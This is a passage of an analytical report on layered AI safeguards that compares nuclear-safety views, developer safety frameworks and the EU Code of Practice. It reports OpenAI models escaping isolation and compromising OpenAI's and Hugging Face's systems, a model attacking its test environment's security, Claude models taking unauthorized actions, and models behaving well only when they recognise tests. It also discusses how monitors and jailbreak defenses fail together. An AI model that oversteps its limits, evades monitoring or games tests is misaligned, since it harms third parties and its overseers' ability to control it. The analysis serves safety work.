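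Dung and Mai stress that these conclusions are tentative. Their lists of techniques and failure modes aren't exhaustive, and the marks don't give probabilities. Two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. Some of the marks are disputable. Dung and Mai suggest in the text that AIs in iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their summary table marks that technique as prone to neither. Cost differs from the other failure modes because a regulator could largely remove it by making the technique compulsory.

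The biggest limitation of Dung and Mai's analysis for a safeguard stack is that all seven techniques it covers shape the model itself. They deliberately left out monitoring and other measures that limit harm from an imperfectly safe model. Their analysis is a good reason to doubt that several training methods amount to several layers, but it isn't evidence about whether training, classifiers and monitoring fail together.

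### What dependence does to each view

A developer can have every layer on a structuralist's list and still have very little protection. Using one base model for refusal training, classification and monitoring could satisfy three items on the list, but a single jailbreak might defeat all three. Requiring a spare for each function, as the N+1 principle does, wouldn't help if the spare had the same weakness.

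Structuralists can respond by asking, for each layer, what else would fail for the same reason, and by limiting what layers may share. For example, a rule might forbid a developer from running its classifier and its monitor on the same base model. Such a rule fits the structuralist view well, since the NRC's rule for advanced reactors already forbids relying exclusively on any single design feature. But almost any two layers share something, even if it is just a building or an employer, and deciding which connections matter requires some idea of how often each one causes failures.

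The rationalist's calculation fails in a different way. Multiplying miss rates is valid only if each rate describes the attempts that reach that layer. In the earlier dispute, the developer could drop monitoring because the classifiers missed only one attempt in 100. Suppose testers measured this figure on ordinary attempts, and the classifiers miss one in ten of the harder attempts that get past refusal training. Without monitoring, the frequency is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times the target.

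Dependence also undermines the rationalist's usual response to uncertainty, which is to add layers. If experts widen the risk estimate because they fear an unknown way of misusing the model, the formula requires another layer. But another layer of the same kind does almost nothing if they fear an unknown cause that would defeat the whole stack. Rationalists therefore need to estimate c separately and decide whether the target is reachable before they count layers.

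### Evidence that diversity helps

After Fukushima, the IAEA recommended making layers independent and diverse enough that a single hazard doesn't challenge them all at once, according to a summary by the British pro-nuclear group SONE, *IAEA Fukushima Report*. The evidence is discouraging for the obvious AI equivalent, which is to use models from different companies.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. From the average correlation, Kohli calculates that adding more similar models would never raise the equivalent above about 2.6 votes. The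 comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8, though the comparison favors them because their majority vote also defined the correct answers. The test used language exercises rather than attempts at misuse, so the exact figures may not apply to safeguards.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested something closer to a real safeguard stack. It examined checks on the actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and four others were AI models acting as judges. The test included 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

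| Pair of checks | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one AI judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Combining different kinds of check worked much better, even though the rules alone were slightly weaker than either judge in the table. Ghanem similarly argues that fixed rules and mathematical proofs can restore independence, but only for the types of fault they cover. Yang's rules had serious gaps in coverage, missing 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection they weren't designed for.

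Yang also tried adding rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. A rationalist who entered the improved rate into the formula would have wrongly concluded that the new rules improved the stack's protection.

The advantage of mixing rules and judges is promising but not firmly established. On another research team's collection, where every check missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about midway between independent and completely dependent. Yang could not establish that they were independent. No attacker in the study adapted to the checks, but someone who knows the rules can phrase an action to avoid them.

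There is even less evidence about diverse training data. Companies train largely on the same public text, so switching vendors doesn't guarantee different data. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues' finding that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, so any benefit from mixing models may shrink. Eslamimehr proves that a developer must reduce c, but not that a second vendor or another dataset would reduce it. A convincing test would be to train two otherwise identical safeguards on different data and count how often both miss the same attempt.

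### People and institutions as independent layers

Human reviewers don't share a base model with the classifier, but they can still inherit its mistakes. If they see only the conversations that monitoring flags, they can't catch anything it misses. Ghanem adds that people who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. A developer could reduce both problems by giving reviewers a random sample of unflagged conversations and hiding the machine's verdicts until they have made their own judgments.

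How well human reviewers perform can matter more than the choice of model. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. If the human stopped all 47, 1.4% of the dangerous actions would get through, and if the human stopped none, 9.8% would. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show which figure is more realistic.

Separate institutions seem more promising, because a DNA company has its own staff, records and reasons to refuse an order. But Ghanem points out that two organizations can meet the usual standard for independent checking, which requires separate technical work, management and finances, and still license the same AI model. A DNA company that vetted customers with the AI developer's model would be less independent. There seem to be no published measurements of how often AI safeguards and DNA screening fail on the same attempt, so the one-in-ten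 figure used for screening above is an assumption.

### Testing layers together

Testing safeguards together measures how much their failures depend on each other, which developers would otherwise have to assume, though it doesn't make the layers independent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around two open models and compared the results with predictions based on testing each safeguard separately. More got through than predicted in every comparison precise enough to tell. The combined safeguards also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

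Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against attacking each safeguard separately and comparing the results, because the attacker can then use a different prompt against each one. In a stack, a single prompt has to get past every safeguard. They also couldn't show that the safeguards failed together because of similar mechanisms. Two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards agreed about as closely as any pair of safeguards did, and much of the remaining overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. If difficulty is the main cause, buying safeguards from different vendors won't remove the overlap. The results also depended on the attacker, and the strongest safeguard did considerably worse against a second kind of attack.

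A developer can also test the remaining layers as if one had already failed, as in the earlier proposal to give testers a working jailbreak and count how often staff stop them. The resulting miss rate is measured only on attempts that reach the later layers, so it already includes any dependence between layers that those attempts reveal. A structuralist could set a passing score for this rate, and a rationalist could use it in place of the ordinary miss rate. For the developer who wants to drop monitoring, the relevant test is how much misuse monitoring catches among attempts that have already beaten the classifiers. If it catches most of them, the classifiers' high score on ordinary attempts is no reason to remove monitoring.

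The emergency pumps at Browns Ferry could have passed separate tests the day before the fire. Even joint tests cover only the causes that testers think to try. NRC guidance therefore includes a program of monitoring, feedback and corrective action as one way to handle completeness uncertainty, the possibility that a risk analysis has left something out. An AI developer that stopped monitoring would lose one of the few ways to discover a shared cause that its tests had missed.

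## How developers decide which safeguards are enough

Apart from any legal duties, a developer's own safety framework determines whether it may drop a safeguard such as monitoring. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in what triggers stronger safeguards, what the company promises to keep regardless of its latest risk estimate, and how the company decides that its safeguards are enough.

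| Developer | What triggers stronger safeguards | What is fixed | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model passes a capability threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and regular risk reports | A written argument about the remaining risk, which the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve |
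| OpenAI | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | A judgment that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | A review before release, and a recommended level of security | A safety case that a governance body within the company accepts |

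All three developers combine the structuralist and rationalist views from nuclear safety. Once a model is capable enough, certain safeguards or procedures apply automatically, as a structuralist would want. The company then judges the remaining risk, as a rationalist would, but none of the three sets a maximum acceptable probability of harm.

### Anthropic's lists of controls

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards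 in place before reaching the next level. The policy was structuralist in that a model that reached a level needed that level's safeguards, however likely or unlikely misuse seemed.

The policy prescribed testing in similar detail, requiring staff to test models every three months and keep a sixfold margin of scale between a tested model and the danger level. A year later, Anthropic reported several lapses. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, which no technique of the time could predict with confidence. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The delay looks trivial, but the margin is a more serious problem for a fixed rule, because a company can't show that it has kept a margin it can't reliably predict.

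Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, replaced many of the listed controls with standards for what they had to achieve. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the revised ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". A model available to the public still had to withstand intensive attacks by testers, but Anthropic could choose the safeguards that achieved this. For internal use and sufficiently trusted customers, the policy required access controls and monitoring instead. The change resembles the NRC's move from requiring a containment building to requiring that something perform the building's function.

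In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as an engineer able to copy a model's weights without help. Anthropic reasoned that large-scale biological misuse was more likely to follow from a jailbreak that works for many users than from theft, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk.

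This is a rationalist's argument for omitting part of a layer, and it may well be right about the relative likelihood of jailbreaks and theft. A structuralist would ask what happens if one of those few employees sells the weights. The timing is also awkward, because the company relaxed the requirement just as it took effect.

### Activating ASL-3 without proof of danger

Anthropic activated ASL-3 without having established that any model was dangerous enough to need it. It later described the evidence on biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available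 by the time they finish.

Waiting for proof would have meant offering the model with weaker safeguards in the meantime. If staff had thought there was a one in five chance that the model had passed the threshold, requiring proof would have meant taking that chance of leaving the public without adequate protection, in order to avoid an expense that was probably unnecessary. Anthropic found that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, so the precaution was easy to justify under either view.

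The company's original trigger for acting was evidence that a model had crossed the threshold, but in practice the company acted when it could no longer show that the model hadn't. OpenAI did the same with a cyber-capable model in 2026.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. However, the ambiguity made this harder, because a company that isn't sure whether it has crossed a threshold has a weak case.

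### From required controls to arguments about risk

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. An Anthropic policy page updated on December 2, 2026 lists version 3.4, from July, as current. In that version, Anthropic drops specific lists of controls for future capability levels, calling them "overly rigid", and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument about the risk from particular kinds of attacker.

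One threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. For these models, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon. For those models, the argument has to hold for well-funded teams too.

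Anthropic treats its existing ASL-3 protections as a fixed minimum, which it promises to maintain or improve. It specifies classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it built to block dangerous questions and answers. The promise also covers access controls for trusted users, continual searches for jailbreaks, and security measures. Under this policy, Anthropic could replace its biological classifiers with something at least as good, but it couldn't drop them even if a new risk estimate were reassuring.

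Anthropic is closer to the structuralist view on dangers it already knows and to the rationalist view on future ones. This makes some sense because a company can specify a safeguard much better after operating it for a year than before anyone has built it. But it also means that Anthropic's firmest promises are about protecting against less capable attackers.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help develop new weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organization RAND. Under its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It explains that one company may be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels alone, and cites RAND's view that the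 top level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argues that a careful company that paused alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. This reasoning changes how the company decides which risks are acceptable. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Under version 3.4, the company explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and may consider the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

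Like any measure of added risk, that comparison can hide a rise in total risk. To reduce this problem, Anthropic requires itself to report the absolute risk too. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

Two situations still oblige Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if necessary:

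- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match their overall reduction of risk.

In a close race where some competitors are careless, neither obligation applies. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

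### What an argument about risk looks like

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its safeguards are enough. It makes eight main claims about the risk that its own models might sabotage its work. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior in general and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". Others concern whether safeguards would limit the harm if a model were misaligned. In the worst case, where the misalignment is general and unnoticed, Anthropic claims only that they are "somewhat likely" to do so.

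Phrases such as "very unlikely" take the place of the rationalist's probabilities. Readers can't multiply these phrases, but they can examine how the claims support each other. Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely" claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the training methods themselves, and tests of the finished models. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

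Combining lines of evidence is reasonable if they are independent. Suppose a skeptic starts with even odds that the model is misaligned, and each line of evidence halves the odds. Four independent lines reduce the probability from 50% to about 6%. If all four are the same evidence in different forms, the probability falls only to 33%. The company lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. This could distort several lines of evidence at once if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

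The list of claims also includes "Threat modeling is sufficient". This claim directly addresses completeness uncertainty, which most risk calculations leave out, but it is also the hardest claim on the list to establish with evidence.

Outside review is one way to test such an argument. The policy requires it when a report covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information an outsider would need to judge the risk. In November 2026, METR published a review of the August report and said the report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

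### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of AI normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of growth into one, so the scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

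Anthropic had trouble applying the earlier versions of this threshold. In February 2026, it determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company revised the definition in April and again in July.

In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. In its amended S-1 securities filing, dated November 10, it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers accelerate.

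Acting on a forecast gives a company time to prepare, which matters because safeguards for automated research would be of little use if they arrived after the acceleration. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast or tell when the company should have made it.

The policy links this threshold to several plans. Anthropic intends to keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, test its models systematically for misalignment, fund unusual security research and publish its findings for outside review. It had also planned to become better than outside hackers at finding jailbreaks in its own safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, after testing an automated attack system against its biological weapons classifiers. It compared the results with those from several months of bug bounties on the same classifiers, in which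 outsiders earn rewards for finding jailbreaks.

Meeting the threshold does not by itself require the company to stop training. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's Swedish news summary *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

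### Flexible or binding commitments

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has defended the more flexible approach. He saw voluntary commitments partly as a way to try out practices that governments could later require. If many large developers adopt a safeguard, or agree that it is important, lawmakers will find it politically and practically easier to require. He hoped that governments would treat such practices as the minimum for regulation. On this argument, a commitment can be useful without being ironclad, because its value lies in showing that a safeguard works and is affordable.

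Anthropic adds that a binding promise can distort the policy that contains it. The company couldn't meet some requirements alone, and it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy. Instead, it chose to publish ambitious goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and to grade its own progress toward them in public.

The argument for binding commitments draws on the same history. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which it needed to comply with ASL-3. Under that policy, safeguards were a condition of launching a model. A goal that the company only grades itself on puts less pressure on staff who want to launch. A promise is also most useful when it is hard to keep. If the developer can rewrite it at that point, the promise holds only for decisions the company would have made anyway.

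Anthropic slowed down in 2026 under the flexible policy. After Claude models took unauthorized actions, it paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). On November 30 the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

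These pauses are good evidence that a company can act without a rule forcing it to. But the company also chooses when a pause ends, and later managers under more commercial pressure could choose differently. Binding lists seem to have worked well for ASL-3, where the safeguards were feasible and affordable. When no single company can provide the safeguards, a binding promise to have them is in effect a promise to stop competing, and Anthropic's rewrite suggests that a company may revise such a promise before it has to keep it.

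In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would bind all companies and require risk assessments, auditing and limits on the speed of development (Amodei, 2026). He calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

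In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. As an acceptance criterion, "sufficiently minimize" allows some remaining risk but doesn't specify how much, or how confident staff must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

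OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Because these decisions depend heavily on judgment, it matters who makes them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

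### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff were measuring how well the company's models could attack software, and had reduced the safeguards so that the tests would reveal the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, they also compromised its systems.

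Retrospective tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but staff had reduced them in this case. Developers have to reduce safeguards to learn what a model can do, so the model has fewer layers around it during the tests used to estimate its risk. With refusals weakened, much depended on isolation, which failed.

OpenAI had also been concentrating its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these were internal use of frontier models and the main runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior. Monitoring didn't cover every training run or other use of a model with tools.

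After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff no longer have to judge whether a particular run is dangerous enough to monitor. For these models, OpenAI had moved from the rationalist approach of allocating monitoring by risk to the structuralist approach of always requiring it.

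The new system starts with classifiers that use little compute and examine the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if these targets are met, a model might have up to an hour between detection and the pause, which is a long time for software that can attack other computers.

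OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the model being monitored. A rationalist would ask how much risk this monitoring removes compared with using the same compute for better isolation. OpenAI didn't publish such a comparison, but a fixed rule was a reasonable choice after a failure that its earlier view of the risk hadn't prevented.

### Astra and the test of "sufficiently minimize"

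On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The company paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. As with ASL-3, the developer acted before it had proof that the model had the capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

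OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its own research systems and staged attacks on them. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, once new security requirements were in place.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating. A model is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

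In the same document, OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra because the model's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It considered both attackers misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions on its own.

OpenAI relied on refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse to guard against attackers, and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal layer's miss rate therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement in one layer, but a persistent attacker can try many times and adapt after each failure.

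For the second route, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident. In this test, the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, though even zero attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The test also targets a failure OpenAI already knew about, so it provides less evidence about other ways a model might exceed its instructions.

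These figures describe separate layers. To show that the whole stack is sufficient, OpenAI would also need to know how often an attempt gets past all the layers and what rate would be too high. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify either, so two reviewers could accept every test result and still disagree about whether to release Astra.

OpenAI added automatic monitoring that can stop Astra's unauthorized actions in public use as well. It hopes to align future models so well that this monitoring never has to stop an action. If it succeeded, the dispute over whether to drop monitoring would return.

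### OpenAI's move toward safety cases

On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Writing the case before training resumes would partly address Feakins and colleagues' criticism that AI safety cases focus too much on release.

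OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes defense in depth across a model's life. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When staff begin using a model, the company tests its alignment and closely monitors its behavior. After public release, the company protects against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The paper also covers incident response and disclosure.

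OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Research systems can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An outsider could test the 35-second limit without estimating how likely a model is to escape, so it is the kind of pass-or-fail requirement found in a deterministic safety analysis. The limit covers only the time after a person or system has decided to stop the model, so if detection takes half an hour, stopping in 35 seconds rather than two minutes makes little difference.

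By November, OpenAI's practice was more structuralist than its written Preparedness Framework, because isolation and monitoring had become standing requirements for its most capable models while the framework still left it to judgment whether safeguards were enough. OpenAI (2026) had described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and in August it announced that it would revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together.

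### Google DeepMind's framework

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and AI research. The framework also takes an exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. Staff run early-warning tests so the company can prepare before a model reaches one of these levels.

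The framework recommends a level of security against theft for each Critical Capability Level, which is close to a fixed requirement. For misuse, the company instead develops safeguards, writes a safety case, and releases the model only if an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The September 2025 version extends this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because such models could be dangerous even without a public release.

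This division makes sense because security has to be in place before a theft, and experts can specify its standard without knowing much about the model. Safeguards against misuse depend more on what the particular model can do and who uses it. But Google DeepMind sets no numerical limit for the remaining risk, so its reviewers face the same problem as OpenAI's.

The security levels are also only recommendations. Google DeepMind reasons that strong security at one company does much less good if other companies with equally capable models lack it. All three developers have thus linked some of their safeguards to what competitors do. This is rational if the aim is to reduce total risk, but it weakens the fixed part of each framework, whereas a nuclear reactor must have containment even if a neighboring plant has none.

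### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these documents. It scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria are grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

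The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice for every criterion would have scored 52%, so developers could improve considerably by learning from each other, but nearly half of the available score depended on things that no framework did well. The frameworks most often lacked numerical risk tolerances, capability thresholds at which the company would pause development, and systematic efforts to find unknown risks. All three matter to the dispute about layers. Without a risk tolerance, rationalists have no target, and without a search for unknown risks, developers can't trust either a fixed list of layers or a risk calculation to cover them.

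The researchers also looked for proof that safeguards suffice. A company gets only partial credit for naming the safeguards it would use. It should also show in advance that these safeguards would keep the risk within the company's limits, and have outsiders verify this. The frameworks contained much better descriptions of safeguards than proof that they would suffice.

The percentages measure what companies have written, so a company could score well while ignoring its own framework, or score badly despite having excellent safeguards. A score of 35% doesn't mean that a company removes 35% of the risk. The criteria also favor the rationalist view, since they reward numerical tolerances and risk models. A company that promised an excellent fixed set of layers without estimating the risk would lose many points that a structuralist might think it deserved.

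The scoring also predates Anthropic's version 3.0 and the Astra case. Anthropic has since begun to publish arguments about its remaining risk, and OpenAI has published test results for a Critical model. There is now more evidence to examine than in December 2025, but neither company has stated how much risk would be too much.

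## What laws and codes demand of developers

A developer can change its own safety framework but not the law. Lawmakers can require every developer to have certain safeguards, as a structuralist would, or limit the risk a model may pose, as a rationalist would. They can also require each developer to publish and follow a policy, leaving the developer to choose between the two views. The European Union combines these approaches, while California and New York rely mainly on published policies.

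### Risk estimates and safety margins in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models make possible. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must show their compliance with the Act in another way.

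The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Before releasing a model, a developer must identify its systemic risks, analyze each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is close to the rationalist's procedure for reactors, except that the developer sets its own acceptance criteria.

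The Code specifies some of the risks that a developer must assess. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, however unlikely it thinks they are. This list resembles the prescribed accidents in a deterministic safety analysis, though the Code has no pass mark for any of them.

For each risk, the developer builds scenarios and a risk model, then estimates the probability and severity of harm. The Code requires "state of the art" methods, which its glossary defines as the forefront of the field, beyond ordinary best practice. But it doesn't name any methods, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which would qualify. An estimate can be a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros, or just the word "moderate", so two companies could both comply with estimates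 that a regulator couldn't compare.

The developer defines "systemic risk tiers" to decide what risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Risk estimates are optional, so a company can comply using capability thresholds alone. The company must explain how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

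The most rationalist provision is the safety margin. When the developer compares a model with its criteria, it must allow for later gains in capability, weaknesses in its tests, and the possibility that people will get around its safeguards. Suppose a model enters a dangerous tier if it can solve 60% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and it solves 45%. Earlier tests understated what models could do by up to 10 percentage points, and the developer expects new tools to add another 5 after release. Together these allowances equal the 15-point gap, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier.

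A company that assumed smaller errors would reach the opposite conclusion, and the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". The Code also has no explicit rule about safeguards that fail together. A developer could multiply the miss rates of its layers as if they failed independently, and a reviewer could object only on general grounds of scientific rigor.

### Flexible safeguards and fixed security measures

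The Code lists eight examples of safety measures, including filtering training data, refusal training, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and gradual release to vetted users, but none is compulsory. The developer must choose measures that are appropriate and robust enough against jailbreaks and attempts to remove the measures by further training.

The developer that wants to drop its monitoring could therefore do so under the Code if it could still justify the remaining risk. It would have to keep gathering information about how its released model behaves, but could do this through user feedback, bug bounties and outside researchers, without scanning conversations. The Code thus requires developers to keep learning about problems after release, but doesn't require a layer that detects and interrupts misuse.

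The Code's security rules are much more structuralist. The developer must protect an unreleased model against a minimum set of attackers, including a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. The developer does not have to estimate how likely such an attack is. It must also protect against insiders, which the Code defines to include senior researchers, industrial spies and the AI model itself.

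An appendix sets 25 security objectives and lists measures for each. For example, the developer must keep a registry of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypt the weights, check at least every six months who has access to them, and run background checks on staff. The developer may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, but must justify the change. The NRC took the same approach with functional containment. The requirement ends when the developer publishes the weights, and doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. These exemptions are sensible for a rule meant to prevent theft, but they mean that only the developer's argument about acceptable risk addresses the risks of open release.

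| Part of the Code | What it fixes | What the developer decides | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
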